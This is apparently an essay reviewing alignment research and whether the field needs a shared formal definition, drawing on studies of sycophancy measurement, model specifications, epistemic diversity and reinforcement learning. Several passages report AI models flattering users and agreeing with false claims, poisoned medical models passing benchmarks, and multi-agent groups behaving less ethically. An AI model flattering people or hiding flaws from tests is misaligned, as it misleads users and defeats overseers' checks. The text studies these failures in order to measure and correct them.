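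The mathematics can also show how large a conflict is. Dai and Xiao cite a study of 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying several incompatible definitions of fairness, if small differences between groups are allowed. A bound in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) helps explain this. Suppose a risk score is calibrated, so that about 30% of people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and that in at least one of the two groups it differs from the actual outcome (0 or 1) by 0.4 on average. Then the two groups' average scores must differ by at least 0.4 times the difference in base rates, either among reoffenders or among non-reoffenders. For base rates of 51% and 39%, that minimum is about 0.05, which many people might accept. For 50% and 20%, it is 0.12. The three ideals of alignment have no common table, so nobody can do this calculation for hallucination and takeover.

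### Training with one method and checking with another

Reis and La Cava want several approaches for a more practical reason. Under their principle of "strategic diversity", developers should look for misalignment with methods unlike the ones they used to align the model. They compare a developer who ignores this to a cleaner who turns on the ceiling light in a room full of insects. Most of the insects run under the sofas, and the cleaner removes the rest. A health inspector then checks the room under the same light and sees no insects. Reis and La Cava call the process "doomed to success" when the training and the test miss the same problems.

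Proponents of keeping several approaches draw on immunology and computer security, where defenders use overlapping methods because they expect each one to fail at some point. They also cite a study in which language models that had learned medical misinformation from their training data did as well as uncorrupted models on standard medical benchmarks. The researchers suggested a different check, which compares a model's claims with a database of known biomedical relationships.

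This is a good argument against using one number as both the training target and the test, as Chen and colleagues did with Petri in their last experiment, but not against a shared object in general. Suppose a behavioural test and an interpretability tool each miss 20% of hidden flaws. Together they miss 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same flaws. To find out how much their misses overlap, someone has to run both on the same models and compare the results, which is much easier with a shared set of test cases.

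More checks also mean more false alarms, as Reis and La Cava acknowledge. Ten independent checks that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless models will together flag about 40% of them. Someone then has to decide which alarms are real, and a common measure of reliability would help with that too. Reis and La Cava themselves ask for shared terminology, open model weights and a common database of known misalignments.

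### Whether there is a stable target

Großmann goes further than Jha and colleagues and argues that alignment is not well defined, partly because people can judge it in hindsight. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by what people knew then, it would have been doing what its users wanted. If transformers later caused great harm, anyone who judged by results would have to call the system misaligned. A term that can cover any bad outcome after the fact doesn't explain much. Großmann therefore wants people to judge a system against a target they fixed beforehand, much as courts judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time.

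But Großmann thinks choosing such a target is very hard, even for narrow questions. When researchers tried to remove gender bias from a language program's representations of words, they broke the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to decide which associations were stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning. Even when people agree on what they want, they may not know what an action will lead to. Helping a drug company improve how a protein binds might be harmless until a pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction.

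The target of alignment also changes, and AI may be one cause. If years of contact with AI systems make people more willing to let those systems act on their own, the systems will have changed the standard by which people judge them. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". One reply is to align AI with principles that a fair process produces, rather than with a fixed set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible, but points out that someone still has to define a fair process. Similarly, the response to Dai and Xiao is that people can build useful systems with conflicting goals, but have to keep making value judgements to manage the conflicts.

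Großmann also doubts that results about alignment can be combined, a main benefit that a formal object is supposed to offer. In one cited study, organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions scored worse on ethics. The agents ran on models trained to follow Claude's constitution. If this result is typical, a guarantee about each agent may give little assurance about the group. Großmann concedes that none of the cited studies began with agents known to be perfectly aligned. They show that ordinary safety training doesn't always carry over to groups, which is weaker than showing that no guarantee could carry over.

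The title, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is stronger than what Großmann defends in detail. Großmann accepts that developers can state narrow targets, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved actions, and may be able to meet them under restricted conditions. So these objections count heavily against a formal account of everything people want, but much less against a guarantee about approved actions. The complaint about hindsight is a reason to write definitions down early, though perhaps a separate one for each system.

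### Clear concepts before mathematics

People who want to wait worry that researchers will turn a vague idea into mathematics too soon and then study the mathematics instead of the idea. They can have this worry without believing that human values conflict or change. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with a PhD in theoretical computer science, describes how researchers make this mistake in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*. "Deconfusion" means making a vague concept clear enough to reason about, and "formalization" means putting it into mathematics, and either can happen without the other.

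Informal arguments about alignment often fail when a colleague finds a weak step or people turn out to disagree about what a word means. Mathematics is a relief after that, because a proved theorem stays proved. This can tempt researchers to make up a definition quickly and explore its properties without checking whether it fits the concept. Shimi writes that he made this mistake with "goal-directedness", the property of acting in pursuit of a goal, and realised it only when John Wentworth pointed it out. He had also written a post arguing that he didn't need to look at what the concept was for, which he later decided was wrong.

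Shimi also warns against judging a definition by the standards of pure mathematics. Leaving out a crucial detail of the concept counts against a model, even an elegant one. In his experience, most successful deconfusion uses only basic tools such as graphs and probability, although newcomers often believe they need advanced mathematics to contribute.

Shimi recommends distrusting any feeling of certainty about a new definition and looking for cases where it fails. In his own work, he looked for cases where his definition barely distinguished a goal from its opposite. He also suggests putting off mathematics and collecting examples of what the concept does and doesn't cover, or building several simple models that contradict one another. A researcher can also define the concept for one use at a time and try to unify the definitions later. A commenter on the post added that this normally takes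 at least three uses, as different from one another as possible, and compared the process to triangulation. Shimi thinks people from philosophy and most social sciences, by contrast, should try more mathematics.

Shimi divides alignment research into defining terms such as "AI" and "well-behaved", working out what those definitions imply, and solving the problem they describe. Different groups can do all three at once, each using its own definitions. He opposes organising the field around one abstraction, such as agency, because understanding it fully might take decades. He also opposes fixing one statement of the problem now, because researchers are still too unsure what "well-behaved" should mean.

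An older, opposing view is that alignment will move from philosophy to mathematics to engineering one piece at a time. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, expected this in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, using the history of causality as a model. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others worked out mathematically when data can reveal causes without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds.

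Muehlhauser recognised that people are much better at turning mathematics into engineering than at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. His example is Solomonoff induction, a formal method of prediction that some very capable people called a complete solution to the problem of learning from experience. It has subtle gaps, and he warned that such a mistake could be fatal if people built it into a powerful AI.

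Shimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, rejected this model for the field as a whole, because "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization." Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied in the comments that Pearl had cleared up real confusion about causality as well as formalising it. He also said that MIRI's mathematical work had always been for deconfusion. Its researchers had tried to sketch how to align a powerful system, had run into puzzles about self-reference and hypothetical choices, and wanted to resolve those first. Shimi answered that even Pearl's account may not be final, because Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, had since questioned some of its assumptions.

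Another commenter made what seems to be the best case for early mathematics, arguing that someone who really understands a concept should be able to formalise it without much more work, so a failed attempt is a warning sign. Researchers who test themselves this way will produce many definitions that look premature. Shimi agreed with nearly all of this, but added that partial clarity is often enough and that many of the field's most useful ideas, such as deceptive AI, were valuable before anyone had formalised them.

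That leaves less disagreement than the titles suggest. A definition that one researcher writes as a test and expects to throw away does little harm, and AI has made such tests easier to produce. But people build their results, software and careers on a unifying object, so a mistake in it is much harder to undo. Ngo's objection to metrics rests on a similar worry. It is reasonable to encourage many early definitions and still resist making any one of them standard.

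But people who want to wait should be able to say what they are waiting for. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, shows how long a field can go without defining its main concept. John McCarthy's proposal for the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name didn't define intelligence, and one later collection lists about 70 definitions. Nguyen sees this as a problem, because each research programme judged progress by its own standards and evaluations risk becoming fragmented, but also thinks a universal definition is probably unrealistic and suggests listing the main features of intelligence instead. If "aligned" is as hard to define as "intelligence", alignment researchers could wait for decades without reaching agreement.

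### How long variety should last

Philosophers of science have studied when a research community benefits from disagreement. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, uses the example of the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Almost every chemist in Europe accepted the theory around 1774, but it had been abandoned by 1804. Kitcher imagines that the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until an experiment by Lavoisier in 1787 reversed the numbers. If every chemist worked on the more probable theory, they would all switch when they heard the result, and nobody would still be working on a theory that was almost as likely to be true.

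A research community can do better if some of its members back the approach that is less likely to work. Suppose ten researchers have a 65% chance of solving a problem if they all take the favoured approach. If only five take it, their chance is 60%, and the other five have a 30% chance with an independent alternative. The chance that at least one team succeeds is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72%. No individual is more likely to succeed by joining the weaker approach, but Kitcher points out that a wish for credit can help, because it may lead some researchers to choose that approach for its smaller number of rivals.

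Zollman (2007) used computer simulations to study how sharing results affects a community of scientists. In the model, scientists repeatedly choose between options whose success rates they don't know for certain, such as two medical treatments. Each scientist uses whichever option looks better at the time, then updates on their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with. In some conditions, the community was more likely to settle on the better option when its members knew less about one another's results.

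This happens because news of an unlucky result can spread. Suppose a new treatment works 55% of the time and the standard one 50%. In a trial of ten patients, the new treatment will cure four or fewer about 26% of the time. If every doctor hears of such a trial and goes back to the standard treatment, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. But if only some hear of it, the others keep using the new treatment, and their better results eventually reach everyone else. Something like this may have happened with stomach ulcers. Doctors had suggested in the nineteenth century that bacteria were involved, but most researchers dropped the idea after a large study in the 1950s failed to find any. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the early 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize.

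Keeping researchers apart can also slow them down, as Zollman found that more reliable communities took longer to reach the right answer. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) showed that the advantage of having fewer connections does not hold up across changes in the model's settings. The more general finding that communities do well if their variety is transient, lasting only long enough to test the alternatives, has held up better. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* emphasises that communities do worse when they are slow to agree on a good theory.

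Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes a later result of Zollman's that may apply to alignment. A community can keep a variety of approaches by limiting the flow of information or by having members with very firm opinions. With both, the variety becomes too stable, and the community does worse than with either alone. Both conditions may well hold in alignment research. Jha and colleagues cite a study showing that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly cite their own side, and many people in each camp have strong views about which dangers are real.

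The models support a period of variety, but they also assume that everyone measures success in the same way. A cured patient counts the same for every doctor, so when one treatment starts to do better, they can all see it and the variety ends. Alignment researchers have no such agreed measure. They can use Zollman's result to defend rival theories, but not to argue that the field can do without a common measure. The result also doesn't support keeping several objects permanently, because in the model one option is best for everyone. If Jha and colleagues are right, a researcher working on demographic bias and one working on AI takeover are not testing two treatments for the same disease, and the model doesn't show whether they should ever converge.

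## What division costs alignment research now

The doctors in Zollman's model can at least agree on who is cured. Marks blames alignment's lack of a shared measure of success for the field's slow growth and its quarrels over priorities, but he argues from experience and doesn't measure the damage. One way to look for damage is to follow a requirement that hardly anyone disputes, such as "do not flatter the user", through the four kinds of alignment work.

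### One requirement in four forms

The requirement to avoid sycophancy is easy to understand but hard to apply. OpenAI wants its models to be warm and polite but not to tell white lies that amount to sycophancy and go against the user's interests. Elsewhere, its Model Spec compares an assistant that says yes to everything to a sycophant. The document therefore uses "sycophancy" for both praising people too much and agreeing with them too much, and doesn't define a threshold for either.

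A reward model reduces the rule to a small part of a single number. Judges compare whole answers, and the model learns which answer they preferred but not why. If they like answers that agree with the user, the model scores agreement higher, regardless of the specification. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed Anthropic's preference data in 2024 and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training against the resulting preference models sometimes increased agreement with the user and made responses less truthful. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most such evidence is observational. It doesn't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm, so we don't know how much is lost at this step.

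Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that "flattery" is more than one thing inside the network. They gave open models simple sums and factual questions in which the user proposed a right or wrong answer, using only questions that the model could answer correctly when the user suggested none. For each behaviour, they subtracted the average activations when it was absent from the average when it was present, which gives a direction in activation space.

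In the network's early layers, the directions for agreeing with a wrong claim and agreeing with a right one were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer. Adding one of these directions to the activations increased the corresponding behaviour and barely changed the others. A developer could therefore train a model to stop agreeing with false claims and still have one that flatters every user.

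Vennemeyer and colleagues counted any effusive praise of the user as sycophantic, whether or not the user deserved it. So they found a direction for praise in general, whereas the specification forbids only undeserved praise.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, tried to put that distinction into a test. They estimate the quality V of what the user wrote and the ability E that one would expect of such a user, both between 0 and 1. The praise a user has earned is

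W = α / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁(V − E))),

where α, β₀ and β₁ are constants fitted to human judgements. The excess is the observed praise minus W, or zero if that is negative. Take α = 1, β₀ = −1 and β₁ = 3 for illustration. A small child with an expected ability of 0.2 who gets a sum right has earned 0.80, and an engineer with an expected ability of 0.95 has earned 0.30. If the model gives each of them praise of strength 0.7, the child's excess is zero and the engineer's is 0.4. The full score does this separately for praise of the person, their effort and their result.

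This study comes closest to measuring what a translation loses. It measured how often each method ranked a response with excessive praise above one without, where guessing would give 0.5. The new score reached 0.919, compared with 0.763 for an earlier measure of social sycophancy and 0.700 for GPT-5.4 acting as a general-purpose judge. A developer who only asks a strong model to look for flattery will miss much of it.

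Some of the loss occurs before any machine is involved, because people don't quite agree on what flattery is. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 responses and agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.742 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Two teachers with more than 30 years in the classroom, given only the definition of praise, reached 0.581 with each other and averaged 0.454 with the researchers. A formula for W can show whose standard the test uses, but it can't remove the disagreement.

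The choice of questions matters even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning but in only 0.3% of those about chemistry, so a test with only chemistry questions would have given it a nearly perfect score.

Other groups have defined sycophancy differently. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) built a measure using psychologists' methods for questionnaires, while *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) divides the behaviour into three combinations of personality traits. Nobody can convert one group's score into another's. This had a practical consequence in Chen and colleagues' study, where AI agents tried a method that worked fairly well on one sycophancy benchmark but barely helped on another.

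So researchers have measured losses at several of these steps, but they used different data and different definitions of flattery, so the losses can't be added up. After OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it blamed the way it had weighted feedback signals. Outsiders couldn't check how much of the fault lay with the weighting and how much with the judges or the tests. Division does cause this problem, but a common definition of flattery and a common set of labelled conversations would be enough to fix it, without a theory of alignment.

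### The document that joins the parts

At present, prose documents connect the four parts. Developers use a specification or constitution to write training examples, to instruct the people and models that grade answers, and to design tests. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people, and usually keeps it zero to three months ahead of its models' behavior. Anthropic also means its constitution for the model. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list several Claude models among the contributors to *Claude's Constitution* and thank the staff who train Claude to understand it.

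Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe how OpenAI measures its models' compliance with the Model Spec, which is written in prose. They selected 225 clauses and wrote 596 short conversations to test them. A grader model receives the whole Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance means in that case. It scores the response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median is at least 6. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

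Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because a trivial clause counts as much as a vital one. With fewer than three conversations per clause, the suite also provides little evidence about any single rule. The note to the grader is most revealing, because it shows that somebody still has to interpret the Model Spec case by case. In theory the document should be enough, they write, but grading is more accurate with the note.

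Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, set a minimum standard for such documents, which is that a company's model should follow the company's rules as judged by the company's own model. They wrote 2,360 prompts, 20 for each statement in three published documents, and tested 16 models. Anthropic's consistency score was 81.6%, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. These scores don't rank how well the models behave, because each company's models were tested against different rules by a different judge, and Google's rules dated from 2022. The team also chose prompts that would produce a spread of good and bad answers, so ordinary users would see different rates.

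In one case, the models' behaviour was better than the rule they were judged against. OpenAI's document told models to help prevent imminent harm, but also to give a disclaimer and only generic advice. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them as non-compliant. A company that trained on those verdicts would have taught its model to be less useful in an emergency.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such faults on a large scale. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had AI models write requests that set the two against each other, such as a request for an exciting story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. Twelve leading models answered more than 300,000 of these requests. The team rated how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and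 measured the models' disagreement by the spread of the ratings.

They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using a majority vote of three AI judges. When five models respond in very different ways and none complies, the rules themselves are a likely cause of the failure, because at least one of the models ought to have complied.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models pass | All five models fail |
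|---|---|---|
| All the scenarios | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Those where the twelve models disagree strongly | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Those where OpenAI's models disagree strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues read the failures and found clauses that conflict. A model that answers a risky but possibly legitimate research question may break a safety rule, and one that refuses breaks the rule to assume good intentions. They also found that quite different responses can all pass. When asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused and all passed, although some suggested safer alternatives and others only refused.

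The judges are a weak point in this study because they agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.42). Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of the responses and OpenAI's o3 to 35.5%. One response outlined a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, as the parent had asked. The o3 judge accepted this because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet treated the omission as a failure of accuracy. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the text, not mistakes. This matters for training as well as testing because, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes, the people and algorithms that rank outputs have to decide for themselves when principles conflict or are vague.

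A document of this kind does perhaps half of what a unifying object would do. It lets a company divide up its work, since dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec and many more use it. It also lets people roughly compare one company's successive models. Outsiders can check compliance with it, although careful judges may disagree. Researchers can't use it to combine results, and it unites only the people who accept it.

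Making the document formal might not fix its faults. OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach real consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely, which they do in prose. But a formal version would expose contradictions sooner. Zhang and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of generated requests to find clauses that conflict, whereas Chouldechova showed with one line of algebra that two definitions of fairness conflict.

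### Who works with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Of the pairs with one author from each field, 16.9% could be connected through a chain of at most five co-author links, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

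The two communities clearly keep apart, but some of the paper's other figures are less dramatic than they look. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of fragility. With shuffled labels the figure is still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the ordinary structure of co-author networks. About half the authors in this network had published work that matched keywords from both fields.

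Such counts depend heavily on how "safety" is defined. When *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) applied a narrower definition to Roytburg and Miller's data, only 27.3% of their safety papers still qualified. Silva separately used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers and found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. Direct harms to society come up in 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers. Race comes up in 8 of the 2,182 safety papers and is central to none.

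That last finding comes closest to showing a harm, because it identifies a subject that one community leaves almost entirely to the other. The other findings show that the communities are separate, but neither study shows that this separation led researchers to duplicate work or miss a useful result. Neither study looks at the divisions between specifications, reward models, interpretability and evaluations. Roytburg and Miller suspect that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. If they are right, a unifying formal object would help less than the joint conference tracks they propose, though they also want shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly.

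Alignment papers may share more mathematics than disagreements in the field suggest. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and 91% don't identify whose values are at issue. Yet 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% use some form of utility maximisation.

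Judging by these figures, the field already has something like a common formal object but no agreed account of what it stands for. However, Smart and colleagues built their sample from four well-known papers, three of them about training models on human feedback, and highly cited papers that cite them. Papers that cite a method for learning from preferences tend to use preferences themselves, so this result was likely. A sample that started from interpretability or formal verification would probably look quite different.

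The reviewers also often disagreed. They report average agreement of around 85%, but agreement on the 15 questions in their table averages about 70%. They agreed 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing. The figures for preferences and utility maximisation are more reliable, with agreement of about 85% on each.

### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

The best-known claim about how division slows alignment research comes from Nate Soares of MIRI, who says that alignment researchers "don't stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. Instead, he says, each new researcher with enough vision to lead tends to start a new direction. His examples include Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Wentworth, Shimi and Kosoy, none of whom, in his view, speeds up the others much. He has tried and failed to get several such people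 to lead work in one direction.

Soares doesn't think anyone is doing something wrong, because the space of ideas is huge, few people have an intuition worth following, and many sciences began this way. He worries about the time this takes. If every direction took exactly 30 years to succeed, ten leaders pursuing separate directions would need as long as one.

Several readers objected to that last step because, if the time each direction needs is random, the field only has to wait for the fastest. Suppose the times are independent and exponentially distributed with an average of 30 years. The first of ten leaders then succeeds after three years on average, which is as good as perfect teamwork. The truth could lie between these extremes. If each direction needs 20 years of groundwork and then a random period averaging ten, the first of ten leaders will succeed after 21 years on average. Pursuing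 many directions also helps if most of them lead nowhere. When each has a 10% chance of being sound, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance that at least one is.

Other replies questioned the facts, pointing out that interpretability and scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems whose work people can't easily check) each have several groups working on them and have grown. If a researcher has spent years failing to attract anyone to a direction, the direction may be unpromising. One reader blamed incentives, saying that academic reviewers make authors build on earlier work, while the forums where much alignment theory appears reward people for reinventing it in their own terms.

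Soares's claim seems roughly true of the people he lists but doubtful for the field now. He picked founders of research programmes, who are the least likely to join someone else's. Research on flattery, by comparison, builds on earlier work quite well. Vennemeyer and colleagues took their method for finding directions, and eight of their nine datasets, from earlier work by Marks and Tegmark, and checked their results on two benchmarks that others had built. Shared techniques and data made this possible without a single formal object. Theorists have fewer techniques and data to share, so a common formal object would probably help them more than it would help experimenters.

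### Costs with other causes

Even complete agreement wouldn't solve some of the problems people blame on division, such as secrecy. Ahmed and colleagues note that OpenAI said little more about its behaviour evaluations until long after the GPT-4o episode. With a common definition of flattery, outsiders would know what to ask for, but a company still wouldn't have to release its reward model.

A shortage of people and money also holds alignment research back. *PSA* argues that surprisingly little work is unarguably a direct attempt to align superintelligent systems, although people often assume much of the safety community does this. This neglect reflects what researchers choose to work on and what funders pay for. The review by Smart and colleagues stopped at 94 papers partly because the team lacked the resources to read more.

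Models also change faster than the research on them. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) tested how models give way under repeated pressure, and found that failure rates were too specific to each version to generalise across generations. Better agreement on concepts wouldn't stop such results from going out of date, but a stable measure would at least let researchers repeat the test on each new model and see what had changed, so the problem is partly due to division.

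Two experiments could separate these causes better than any existing study. In the first, a human panel would label a few thousand responses for flattery under one written definition. Researchers would score the same responses with a grader given the specification, a reward model, a direction in the activations and the current sycophancy tests. Each method's disagreement with the panel would measure the loss at that stage. In the second, researchers would replace one stage at a time with the panel's verdicts, retrain the model and see how much flattery disappears.

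The second would test whether a common object speeds up research. AI agents like those in Chen and colleagues' study make this affordable. Half the teams, chosen at random, would work with one shared definition and test, and each of the others would choose its own. All teams would have the same models and budget, and access to one another's results. The panel would judge the final models on new conversations, and a fresh team would try to combine the best methods from each half. The outcome is uncertain because shared measures should make results easier to combine, but Chen and colleagues found that agents that all optimize for one benchmark may improve little else.

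Such experiments would settle the matter for flattery and similar faults in present models. *Disagreements about Alignment* explains why they might not settle it for the dangers that worry Soares. In most sciences, researchers test rival frameworks by running experiments for which the frameworks predict different results. Alignment researchers can't yet test their methods on systems far more capable than today's, and they disagree about how much they can learn about such systems from current ones. Those who think they can learn nothing would have no reason to change course, whichever teams won.

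## What value functions did for reinforcement learning

Other fields have worked with a shared formal object for decades, though we can't compare them with versions of the same fields that lacked one. Reinforcement learning is the clearest theoretical case, because much of the field rests on the value function and the Bellman equation that defines it.

A reinforcement learning agent, such as a game-playing program, starts in some state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and arrives in a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. Researchers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The return is then

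r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value V(s) of a state s is the average return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy.

Take a corridor of three rooms, A, B and C. The agent walks from A to B and from B to C, and gets a reward of 1 when it leaves C, which ends the task. The other moves earn nothing. If γ is 0.9, C is worth 1, B is worth 0.9 and A is worth 0.81. Nobody has to add up the whole future to work this out, because each value depends only on the next reward and the value of the next state, s′:

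V(s) = the average of [r + γV(s′)].

This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For the best possible policy, the equation uses the action with the highest average.

An agent that doesn't know the values can guess 0 everywhere and use the equation to correct itself. This is temporal-difference learning. After each step the agent calculates an error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

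and moves V(s) part of the way towards the corrected figure. If it moves halfway each time, its estimates in the corridor develop like this.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one walk | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After two | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After three | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Correct value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each walk carries information about the reward back by only one room, but the agent can reuse what it has learned. If someone opens a door into B from a new room, the agent can estimate the new room's value as soon as it steps through, without walking to the end again. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program learned this way, using a neural network to estimate values across about 10^20 positions, and eventually played better than the best people.

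### One quantity under several names

Control engineers and operations researchers had used the value function since the 1950s, before reinforcement learning was a field. They called it "cost-to-go", the expected cost still to come, and calculated it by dynamic programming, which can work backwards from the end as in the corridor but needs an accurate model of what each action does. Psychologists studying trial-and-error learning in animals needed no such model, and mostly worked without the equation. The two groups had little contact until the 1980s. In 1989 Chris Watkins combined their ideas in Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state from experience. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) then presented reinforcement learning to a conference of control engineers in their own terms, as a simple and direct approach to adaptive optimal control.

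In 1997 the neuroscientists Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that short bursts of dopamine carry the error δ. A monkey's dopamine neurons fire more when it gets unexpected juice. Once a light reliably comes before the juice, they respond to the light instead, and their firing drops if the juice then doesn't come. The equation produces the same drop in the corridor, where an agent with correct values has an error of 0 at every step, but an error of −1 if the final reward is missing.

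Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, has tried to turn this overlap into an explicit shared framework. Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, describes an agent that exchanges actions, observations and rewards with the world. Inside it are four components:

- perception, which summarises what has happened so far
- a reactive policy, which picks an action quickly
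- a value function
- a transition model, which predicts what an action would lead to.

He chooses neutral words because each discipline has its own. A psychologist's "organism" and "stimuli", for example, are a control engineer's "controller" and "state".

Sutton includes an idea in the model only if someone can argue that it matters to most of the fields involved. This excludes vision, language and everything else specific to our world. The model also omits curiosity and exploration, and Sutton left out one of his own favourite ideas, that agents set themselves subtasks, because too few people share his enthusiasm for it.

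The rule makes agreement easier, since each discipline can keep its other concepts for its own use. It would be harder to apply to alignment, because the three ideals that Jha and colleagues describe have so little in common that their intersection might leave out what each group cares about most.

### What the function did for its users

The value function helps most with combining results, one of the four benefits a shared object can bring. If every estimate in a table of values is within ε of what the Bellman equation gives when applied to that same table, then every estimate is within ε / (1 − γ) of the true value. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, local errors can add up to at most 0.1, however many states there are. Alignment researchers have no such result. The bound weakens as the agent looks further ahead, and at γ = 0.99 with the same ε it is 1, which would be useless in the corridor.

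The same equation lets outsiders check a result without knowing how it was found. Someone given the three values for the corridor can confirm them with two multiplications. In a large problem, though, nobody can visit every state, and the checker also needs to know how the world responds to actions, so in practice people test large systems by running them.

Researchers can also divide the work, because one group can improve perception and another planning as long as the parts exchange states and values. *Reward is Enough*, a lecture based on a 2021 paper by Silver, Singh and colleagues, uses Go as an example. Earlier researchers had treated shape recognition, local tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate goals. AlphaGo's developers aimed only at winning, and all three abilities emerged in one system. The lecture also claims that, across AI, giving each ability its own goal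 brought great progress in specialised areas but made the pieces very hard to combine. Sutton co-wrote the paper, so this is an advocate's history, but it describes a problem much like the one alignment researchers have with specifications, reward models and evals.

Value functions are least useful for comparing methods. On a single task, the policy with the higher value at the start is better by definition. But multiplying all the rewards in a task by ten multiplies all the values by ten, so values from different tasks are no more comparable than scores from different reward models. The field's usual measure, average reward in standard environments, doesn't require a value function.

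Reinforcement learning could have been productive because the value function was the right object or because researchers shared it, and the order of events suggests that it was right first. Dynamic programming had been useful to engineers for about thirty years before many learning researchers took it up. The dopamine results support this too, since agreement among researchers can't explain why an equation from control theory fits recordings from monkeys. Sharing the value function then led to ideas that neither group had before, including Q-learning. The groups came to share it because it solved problems they already had, which is how Kwa, following Kuhn, expects a paradigm to spread.

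The Bellman equation follows from defining the goal as a discounted sum of rewards, not from a discovery about the world. It is therefore right for a problem only if the goal has that form.

### Goals that no reward expresses

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of whatever we mean by a goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests a precise version of the claim. Its rewards are "Markov", meaning they depend only on the current step. In a simplified form of one of its examples, a robot alternates between two rooms and switches on a red or a green light in each. The designer wants different colours in the two rooms and doesn't mind which room is red.

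No Markov reward expresses this. Whatever points the designer gives for each colour in each room, red–green and green–red have the same combined total as red–red and green–green, because each pair of policies uses each colour once in each room. So if both acceptable policies earn the maximum, both unacceptable ones must too.

Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small random environments and found that, in nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks were impossible to express with a reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer may need to know where the agent will operate. They found efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward for a given task and environment or report that none exists. Adding information to the state is often a simple remedy. If the robot's state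 includes the colour of the last light, for example, rewarding a contrast is easy. But a state that includes everything that ever happened would be far too large to learn from.

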